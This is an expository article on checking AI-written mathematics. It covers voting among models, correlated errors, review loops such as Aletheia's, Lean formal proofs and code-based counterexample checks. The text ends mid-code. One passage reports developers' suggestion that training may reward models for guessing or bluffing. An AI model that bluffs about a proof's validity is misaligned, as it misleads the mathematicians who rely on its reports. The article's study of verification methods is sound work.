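# Verifying AI-produced mathematics with code execution and formal proof instead of agreement between models

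## What has to be checked in AI-written mathematics

AI models can now take an open research problem in mathematics, propose an answer, work out a proof and write it up as a paper, often within hours. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, and a long proof can take an expert weeks or months. Verifying AI-produced mathematics means finding out which results are right when there are far more than experts can read. People do this by asking other AI models whether a result is right, running programs that test a claim, using software that checks every step of a proof, and reading the proof themselves.

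On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published four days later, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 in the release and special cases of another 27%. Counterexamples make up 21% of the results, and most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this to between $100 and $1,000, but stress that the conversion is very rough.

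Mathematicians reacted with excitement and alarm, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) recounts, and they had to work out which papers to believe. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

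None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The retractions are weak evidence that Lean helps, because all three go back to a single mistake. Since more than half the papers had no Lean code, a single mistake was more likely than not to fall among them even if Lean made no difference.

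*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." For an earlier batch of ten results, presented in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company had helped formalize the proofs in Lean and had taken responsibility for their correctness. That was manageable for ten results, but with 722 papers, much of the checking fell to whoever wanted to use them.

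### Where the errors can be

A paper can have errors in its answer, its statement, its argument, or the connection between the argument and any accompanying code. Each needs its own check, because checking one may miss errors in the others.

The answer is the paper's conclusion, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a particular object such as a counterexample. An answer can be right even when everything offered in its support is worthless, since a coin toss gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time.

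The statement is the exact claim, with its hypotheses and the definitions of its terms. Mathematicians often pose problems loosely, trusting colleagues to know which trivial cases to leave out. A model may therefore give a correct proof of an easier version than the one people cared about, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

The argument is the chain of steps from what is already known to the statement. The sign error was a fault in the argument. Such a fault leaves the claim unproved, though not necessarily false, and can undermine other papers that rely on it. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof takes 62 pages and, as Leech and colleagues point out, depends on two other new papers from the same release, so a reader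 has to check those as well.

The link between the written argument and its supporting code also has to be checked. The code, whether a search program or a formal proof in Lean, can be correct and still not support what the text claims. A search program may have covered a smaller range than the text states. Lean code may prove a corollary but not the paper's main theorem, as happened with some of the October papers. A less serious mismatch occurs when the Lean code proves the right theorem by a different route from the paper's. The theorem then stands, but nobody has checked the argument that human readers will learn from and try to reuse.

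### Four kinds of check

The easiest way to check AI-written mathematics is by model agreement. Someone gives the same problem to several models, or to one model many times, and compares the answers, or gives a finished proof to several models and asks each whether it holds. The result is a vote, such as seven of eight models answering that the proof is complete. The claim needs no special preparation, so this method can cover any mathematics that can be typed into a prompt, including the parts that no program can test. But anyone who relies on the vote has to assume that the models would not all make the same mistake, and they might, since they learn from much the same text.

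A code check is a deterministic program that takes a claim or a proposed object and returns pass or fail. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm this with simple arithmetic, without repeating the search. Data that lets a simple program confirm a result without redoing the work that produced it is called a certificate. The user of a code check still has to trust that the program tests the right property and that the computer ran it correctly. The user also has to ask how much of the claim the test covers, because one counterexample refutes a general claim, but a million successful cases don't prove a statement about all whole numbers.

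In a formal proof, both the claim and its proof are written in the language of a proof assistant. This software accepts or rejects the proof, and it can list every assumption on which an accepted proof rests. It applies the same rules of logic to each step, so a step with the wrong sign would fail whether a person or a model wrote it. The user still has to trust the software, the listed assumptions, and the translation of the claim from ordinary mathematical prose into code. This translation is called autoformalization when AI does it.

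A human reader can examine the paper, the code, the formal statement and another reader's objections. The reader then gives a judgment, often with corrections, and sometimes comes to understand why the result holds in a way that helps with other problems. Everyone else has to trust the reader's competence and patience. Formal proof can greatly reduce how much has to be read. One October paper proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement has nine lines and uses a definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A reader who trusts Lean and that library can settle whether the theorem is true by studying those nine lines and running the checker. But someone has to study the formal statements. On 10 October, Leech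 and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the ones in the release matched the original problems, and five weeks later Xena reported that people had still not carried out the necessary tests for many of the papers.

### Statements and proofs in Lean

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that it is better done by computer, using software called a proof assistant. Proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), but mathematicians mostly use Lean, an open-source system that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

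Here is a small theorem in Lean. The file that contains it would begin with the line `import Mathlib`, which loads the library.

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  exact Even.add ha hb
```

In English, it reads: "Let a and b be natural numbers. Suppose that a is even (call this fact ha) and that b is even (call this fact hb). Then a + b is even. Proof: the library theorem Even.add, applied to ha and hb, gives exactly this."

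A name chosen by the writer follows the keyword `theorem`. The formal statement runs from the name to `:=`, and the proof follows. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands for building a proof. This proof needs only one, `exact`, which supplies a fact that matches the goal precisely.

Both `Even` and `Even.add` come from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Hales gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Mathlib defines `Even a` to mean that a equals some number added to itself. If the author of the file had defined `Even` differently, the three lines would look the same but mean something else. Human experts check what goes into Mathlib, so a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions is easier to trust than one that relies on the author's own.

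Lean requires only that a statement make sense, so a false statement can compile, meaning that Lean processes it without an error. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, although no proof of it can. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, gives the correct version, which uses `ℕ+`, the positive natural numbers, instead of `ℕ`. A human reader has to catch that one-character difference, because Lean cannot check whether a statement expresses the theorem its author intended.

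The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Tactics can be elaborate programs and may contain mistakes, but they produce a fully detailed proof object, which the kernel checks against the statement, much as a programming language checks that a function returns a value of its declared type. If a tactic or an AI model produces nonsense, the kernel rejects it. So the user needs to trust the kernel but can ignore how the proof was produced. A fault in the kernel would be more serious, and Lean has had such a fault.

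Two features let a file compile without a complete proof. The first is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. If one replaces the last line of the theorem above with `sorry`, Lean issues a warning but treats the theorem as proved, and it would do the same for the claim that 2 = 3. Authors use `sorry` to outline a long proof and fill in the pieces later, so a half-finished project contains many of these placeholders.

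The second is the axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. All of mathematics needs some axioms, and Lean comes with a few standard ones, but anybody can add another in a single line. overreacted adds the axiom that 2 = 3 and uses it to prove that 2 + 2 = 6. A tactic called `rewrite` replaces each 2 in the goal with a 3, giving 3 + 3 = 6, which Lean confirms by calculation, and the proof compiles. Each step follows correctly from the assumptions, but the new axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

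The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, reveals both. It lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those that enter through other theorems. When overreacted ran it in July 2025 on an unfinished human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the list had four entries. Three were standard: `propext` (statements that imply each other count as equal), `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating related objects as equal). The fourth, `sorryAx`, meant that the theorem still depended on a missing proof.

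## What agreement between models shows about an answer or a proof

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes by juries. It assumes that every juror has the same chance of reaching the right verdict, that this chance is above one half, and that jurors err independently, meaning that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 90% with nine. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse.

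The same logic applies to votes among AI models, and the right answer needs a smaller share of the votes when a question has many possible answers. If it gets 40% and the rest scatter over many wrong answers, it still wins. But the theorem assumes independent errors, and AI models' errors are not independent.

### What a vote is worth when errors are correlated

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two models, or two samples of one model, tend to fail on the same problems. It is 0 when one failure gives no information about the other and 1 when the two always fail together. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the usual formula for the number of independent votes to which N correlated votes amount:

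```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the votes are independent, the variance of their average (a measure of how much it fluctuates) is the variance of a single vote divided by N. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because each vote tends to move with the N − 1 others. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance, which is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Eight votes with ρ = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. More votes soon stop helping because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a thousand votes are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

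*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this idea to nine models on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On three datasets, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes. The best single model clearly beat the panel on two of the datasets and trailed it by 0.2 percentage points on the third. The exact figures may not carry over to mathematics.

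The easiest vote to hold is self-consistency, which samples one model many times and takes the most common answer. Nitarach used it in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, taking eight samples per problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Over 21 runs, the vote got 39.3 problems right on average and 42 in the best run. According to the organizers, 20 samples from the same model contain at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the problems. Part of that gap comes from the extra samples, but Nitarach attributes it mainly to right answers that were sampled and then outvoted.

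Nitarach tried to get the samples to make different mistakes by telling them to use different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases. Three mixtures of strategies scored between 38 and 40, which is within chance variation of the original result. Switching to a smaller model from the same developer lowered the score by eight problems. In this competition, the accuracy of each vote mattered far more than attempts to make the votes different.

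### The shared-error floor

The shared-error floor is the probability that every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. Comparing answers cannot detect these errors, because the models agree just as they would if they had all solved the problem.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for the floor from four numbers. They are the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the shared-misconception rate s. The last of these is the probability that a model, when it errs, gives the particular wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give. Liu assumes that each problem has its own difficulty, which sets the chance that any model solves it. Difficulty varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and this variation is what makes the models fail together. The result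 is:

```
floor = s^M × the product, for j = 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)
where k = 1/ρ − 1
```

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. The factor s^M is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer.

If three models each have accuracy 0.7, with an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.5, then k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.7. The product is therefore 0.7/2.33 × 1.7/3.33 × 2.7/4.33, or 0.30 × 0.51 × 0.62. The first model errs on 30% of problems, the second errs on 51% of those, and the third errs on 62% of the problems the first two both get wrong. All three are therefore wrong on 9.5% of problems. Multiplying by 0.5³ gives a floor of about 1.2%. If the errors were independent, the floor would be (0.3 × 0.5)³, or 0.34%, so correlation makes it about three and a half times as high.

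Under the same assumptions, all three models are right on 46% of problems, so about 2.5% of unanimous answers are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1, the floor is the full 9.5%, and 17% of unanimous answers are wrong. Adding models also helps less for a yes-or-no question. Going from three to five cuts the floor from 9.5% to 4.9%, compared with 1.2% to 0.15% in the original example.

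To use the formula, users have to measure accuracy, correlation and the shared-misconception rate on problems with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred problems from the same field are enough. Nobody has such a collection for open research problems, so users can only extrapolate from easier ones.

### The case for agreement

Liu's experiments are the best evidence for using agreement to check short answers. For each problem in seven public tests, Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 12 candidate solutions. A panel of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved each problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. Liu selected the candidate whose final answer matched the answers of the most panel members. The study compared this method with self-consistency among the 12 candidates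 and with having a single model score each candidate from 0 to 10.

The table gives Liu's results in percent. "Best possible" is the share of problems for which at least one of the 12 candidates was right. The last column is the panel's measured shared-error floor.

| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Model scores candidates | Panel | Best possible | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 |
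| AIME 2025 (school competition) | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 1.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

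The panel did best on every test. Its largest gain over self-consistency, 20 points on AIME 2024, was only six problems, so the 7-point gain on OlympiadBench's 674 problems is stronger evidence. Having a model score its own candidates did worse than choosing the most common answer on five of the seven tests.

Liu attributes the panel's advantage to lower error correlation. Across five of the tests, that correlation averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different developers. Thirty-two samples of one model at 0.68 are worth 1.4 votes by the formula for effective votes, while four models at 0.47 are worth 1.7. On AIME 2024, a vote among 32 samples of Qwen3-235B got 43% right, and the four models, voting directly on the answer, got 70%. Some of that difference could come from the other models being stronger. When Liu compared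 panels of equal average accuracy, different models still scored 12 to 17 points higher on AIME 2024 than repeated samples of the same model, but the advantage almost vanished on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

In competition mathematics, answers that all four models agreed on were almost always right. The models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Every unanimous answer on the two AIME tests was right, but only 77% of the unanimous answers on GPQA were.

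Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics, which is true of AIME and MATH-500. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can easily differ. But finding no shared errors on 60 problems is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. On OlympiadBench the panel was unanimously wrong on 4% of the problems, nearly twice the 2.2% that Liu's formula predicted. The floor was highest on MMLU-Pro, where each question offers ten options and models that err often pick the same one.

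Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel had agreed on an answer that the grading program marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a format the program did not recognize. In the other four, the models had all made the same assumption. One question asked for an enthalpy of formation, the heat that goes into forming a compound. All four models used the usual textbook unit and gave 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram.

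### When models agree on a wrong answer

The results are much less encouraging for a single model's agreement with itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question on GPQA and AIME. Agreement among the samples predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would mean that ranking questions by agreement gives the same order as ranking them by correctness).

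GPT-4.1, the largest model in the family, had the most agreement among its samples. In 77% of cases on GPQA, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had less agreement and was slightly more accurate. So greater agreement in one model than in another is no evidence that its answers are better.

The 48% is a poor estimate for today's models in mathematics. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering, and GPQA questions have only three wrong options each, so wrong answers can easily match. When Ding's participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, its error rate on high-agreement answers was 28%, compared with 39% without that instruction.

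Current leading models reason at length. This makes them more accurate, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike, as Althoubi (2026) found with two Qwen3 models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing anything else, so the comparison isolates its effect. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five tests and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning on, for both models on all five tests. For the larger model, the rate rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 10% to 19% on AIME problems.

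Reasoning models are wrong less often, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct, but their samples are more likely to agree when they are wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% when reasoning was on. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether the models reasoned or not. Giving more weight to confident votes did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

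Different models share errors too. Kim and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that models often agree on wrong answers, especially when they come from the same family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether pairing models from different families solves the problem. They had pairs of models judge whether fixed claims were true, and measured how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, the probability that both do is:

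```
p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the weaker model makes every error the better model makes.

In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations instead of their text. Errors had an average correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Yet both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, hardly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Mixing families made little difference because, by the formula, correlation accounted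 for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Mixing developers helped more in Liu's tests, but there the models gave answers, so two models could both be wrong and still disagree, which is impossible when they only judge whether a claim is true.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give the models each claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on their rate of shared errors. This method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that have learned to be consistent make mostly errors of that kind.

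Counting votes also discards the arguments behind them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that merges the steps several solutions have in common and asks a model to compare the arguments where the solutions diverge. This beat majority voting by about three points on average. On school word problems where the majority was wrong but some solution was right, the method chose the right answer 65% of the time. The experiments used small, older models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones, but examining specific steps also matters for proofs.

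### Review loops for written proofs

If ten models try to prove the same theorem, all ten attempts end with that theorem whether or not the argument holds, so models cannot vote on a proof by comparing final answers. Two correct proofs may also have no steps in common. Models can vote on whether a particular proof is right, but because the verdict is yes or no, all the models that are wrong give the same verdict. They also all read the same text, so one misleading passage can mislead them all, whereas each model in Liu's panel had to work out an answer itself.

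Most systems that write proofs in ordinary language therefore use reviews to improve the proof as well as to judge it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe such a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that demands full proofs. A model writes a solution and then improves it in a second attempt, because a single attempt often uses up the model's reasoning allowance before it solves the problem. The same model, with different instructions, then reviews the solution step by step. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the text does not establish it. An optional step removes mistaken objections. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The loop accepts a solution only after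 it has passed review five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

Review by a model can make written proofs much better. The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When an outside evaluation instead had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its own best one, the models earned between 21% and 38% of the marks. At a university-level contest held after Huang and Yang published their code, the loop raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58% to 95%.

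These results do not show how often the reviewer accepts a flawed proof. Huang and Yang report that it seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often it does. Requiring a proof to pass five reviews helps with flaws that the reviewer overlooks by chance. If each review has an independent one-in-five chance of missing a flaw, the flaw survives all five about once in 3,000 times. But if the reviewer takes a false lemma to be true, it can make the same mistake in all five reviews.

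Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses a similar loop, with separate parts that generate, verify and revise a proof. Its developers found that a model could recognize flaws it had missed while writing a proof once they separated the finished proof from the reasoning that had produced it (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). They suggest two possible reasons: training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, and a long record of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

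Aletheia can also return no solution, which makes the solutions it does return more reliable. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. For a mathematician with little time to check proofs, fewer but more reliable answers are often better than an answer to every question.

### How often reviewers pass flawed proofs

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the largest test of such a loop on research questions. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The loop returned 212 solutions that its own reviewer rated as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found fundamental flaws in 137 (68.5%). Another 50 were correct proofs of something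 other than what Erdős had meant to ask. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and in several of those cases the answer was already in the literature.

The 68.5% is the share of accepted proofs that were flawed, and it depends heavily on how many problems the model could solve. Even a careful reviewer will accept more bad proofs than good ones if nearly all the proofs it sees are bad. The loop returned a fundamentally flawed proof for 137 of the 700 problems, or about a fifth. The model keeps revising until the reviewer has no more objections, so the errors that remain tend to be ones the reviewer cannot recognize.

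Many of the 50 misread problems resulted from differing conventions. The database defines certain technical terms, but Aletheia had not received these definitions and often chose another legitimate meaning. Its reviewer, which ran on the same underlying model, accepted the choice. More reviews by similar models would probably not have caught these errors, which resemble the shared mistake over kilojoules per gram.

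A newer version of Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. Two runs of the loop, using different base models, each returned solutions to the same six problems. A majority of the experts consulted judged nine of the 12 solutions correct. Of the other three, one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one misinterpreted the question. For each of the six problems, at least one run produced a solution that most experts accepted, but expert review was needed to identify it.

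In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested model reviewers on proofs from First Proof that people had already labeled as valid or invalid. They chose two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate reviewers facing mathematics that is too hard for them. Each model reviewed each proof 16 times, and the researchers set the number of votes needed for rejection so that at most 5% of valid proofs would fail. At that setting, the models rejected only 36% and 43% of the invalid proofs. On another set of problems, increasing the number of reviews to 64 brought little further improvement.

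Nie and colleagues got better results by splitting the reviewer's job in two. One part of their system lists possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. Another takes each alleged error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This raised the rejection rate to 58% and 60% with the same two models, at the same 5% limit. The split helps because it is easier to judge a specific objection than to decide whether anything is wrong in pages of argument.

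*One-Sided Verification* also reports results with leading commercial models in place of the weak ones. With these models, the system found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the errors. The preprints' main conclusions survived after corrections. In a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, the system found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Those rounds used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, so strong models can also miss errors.

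Stricter procedures can do well on small samples. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary model reviewers with an agent that checks each step separately, using 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. The ordinary reviewers missed the flaws in the invalid proofs and raised false objections to valid ones. The step-by-step agent caught all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It did not confirm the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. With only 10 invalid proofs, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%.

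The most favorable result comes from *QED* (2026), an open-source system that uses several agents to write proofs. Its reviewer, running on GPT-5.5, examined 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17, all of which experts then accepted. This sample is also small, so the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 16%. The reviewer also rejected 92% of the candidates, some of which may have been correct.

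These results vary too much to give a general error rate for AI review of proofs. The rate depends on the reviewer, how strict it is, and what share of the proofs are correct. People who hear that a model has approved a proof usually don't know any of these things.

### Deciding what to check next

Agreement between models is more useful for deciding which answers and proofs to check first than for deciding whether they are correct. A wrong proof that wins a vote takes up some of an expert's time if the expert then checks it, but it can enter the literature if the vote is the only check.

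If 5% of a batch of candidate proofs are correct, an expert who reads them at random will go through about 20 for each correct one. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how much a reviewer reduces this work. If the reviewer rejects 36% of flawed proofs and 5% of valid ones, as the weaker of their two voting models did, the expert reads about 14 for each correct proof. With the split reviewer, which rejects 58% of flawed proofs, the expert reads about nine. This saves real work, even though eight of those nine proofs are still wrong. Similarly, the Aletheia loop cut 700 Erdős problems to 212 solutions, few enough for a small team to manage.

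Disagreement can also show where more computing is worthwhile. Ding found that agreement works better for this than as a measure of confidence. Liu had two models answer every problem and added two more only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of using all four models every time, with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four. On AIME 2024, where the models disagreed more, it took 3.2. Liu also used agreement as a training signal when no answer key was available.

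Sending only disagreements for further checking misses the problems on which every model makes the same mistake. The remedy is to check a random sample of the unanimous results by a method that does not rely on the models' judgment. If all 300 results in a sample are correct, the error rate among unanimous results of that kind is probably below 1%. If several are wrong, the vote is not reliable enough to use alone, however many models take part.

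## Checking a claim by running code

For many mathematical claims, a program can replace the models' judgment. How strongly a passed test supports a claim depends on the kind of test. The table lists the main kinds from strongest to weakest, assuming the test itself is correct. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or Sage, is software that manipulates formulas symbolically.

| Code check | What a pass shows |
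|---|---|
| Exact test of a proposed object | Proof that the object has the tested property, which can also refute a general claim |
| Exhaustive check of finitely many cases | Proof for those cases |
| Symbolic derivation in a computer algebra system | Proof for polynomial algebra, strong evidence for most other derivations |
| Numerical comparison to high precision | Strong evidence at best, sometimes weak |
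| Search that finds no counterexample | Usually weak evidence for a general claim |

### Searching for counterexamples

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. This Python program looks for the first exception among the first thousand values of n:

```
from math import isqrt

def is_prime(m):
    return m > 1 and all(m % d != 0 for d in range(2, isqrt(m) + 1))

for n in range(1000):
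    value = n*n + n + 41
    if not is_prime(value):
        print(n, value)
        break
```

The function `is_prime` tries every possible divisor from 2 up to the square root of m. That is enough, because if m is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them is no larger than the square root.

The values of n² + n + 41 are all prime for n = 0 to 39, rising from 41 to 1,601. At n = 40, the program prints 1681 and stops. The formula gives 41 × 41 here, since 40² + 40 is 40 × 41 and there is another 41 to add. The claim is therefore false, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying 41 by 41.

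If the program had stopped at n = 30, all 31 values it tested would have been prime, and the false claim would have looked plausible. The corrected claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. The same program proves this, because it tests all 40 cases before it reaches the exception.

Testing more cases does not always help, because some patterns change only at sizes that no computer can reach. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects. The task was to find a set of N numbers that makes the larger of two counts, its distinct sums of pairs and its distinct products of pairs, as small as possible. Working modulo primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets for which this larger count was slightly below N^1.5,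 the best general upper bound known. The researchers attributed the improvement to the small size of the sets and concluded that it would disappear for large ones. The relevant formula contains log log N, which grows only from about 2.3 for sets of the size they tested to 5.4 for a set of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers.

Spot checks give stronger evidence when a claim predicts exact values. For another problem, Georgiev and colleagues had an AI-derived formula for the size of certain sets, one for each prime, and compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. A wrong formula would probably have failed at once, so the matches gave them some confidence. In the four-dimensional version, they had only an approximate formula with an unspecified error term, so no computed size could contradict it and they had to check the proof by hand.

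### Testing an object exactly

When a search does find something, a much simpler program can often test it. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, distinguishes certificates of this kind, which prove an answer correct if they are valid, from consistency checks, which a wrong answer can pass. An example of a consistency check is confirming that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs.

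The Zarankiewicz problem asks how many ones a table of zeros and ones of a given size can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. In the simplest version, no two rows may both have ones in the same two columns. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that search for such tables. To check a proposed table, a program counts the ones and compares every pair of rows. The check involves no rounding, and a pass proves that a table with that many ones exists. It does not prove that no table has more ones, which would require an argument about all tables of that size.

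An exact test also settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939, in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps that use n polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is computed from the derivatives of the polynomials. Where it is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points anywhere go to the same place.

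Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample in three dimensions with the AI model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The program below checks it in SymPy, a free algebra system for Python:

```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, Rational, expand

x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
a = x*y + 1
b = z*a**2 + y**2*(3*a + 1)
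F = Matrix([a*b, y + 3*x*b, x*(2 - 3*x*y - z*x**2)])

print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))

h = Rational(1, 2)
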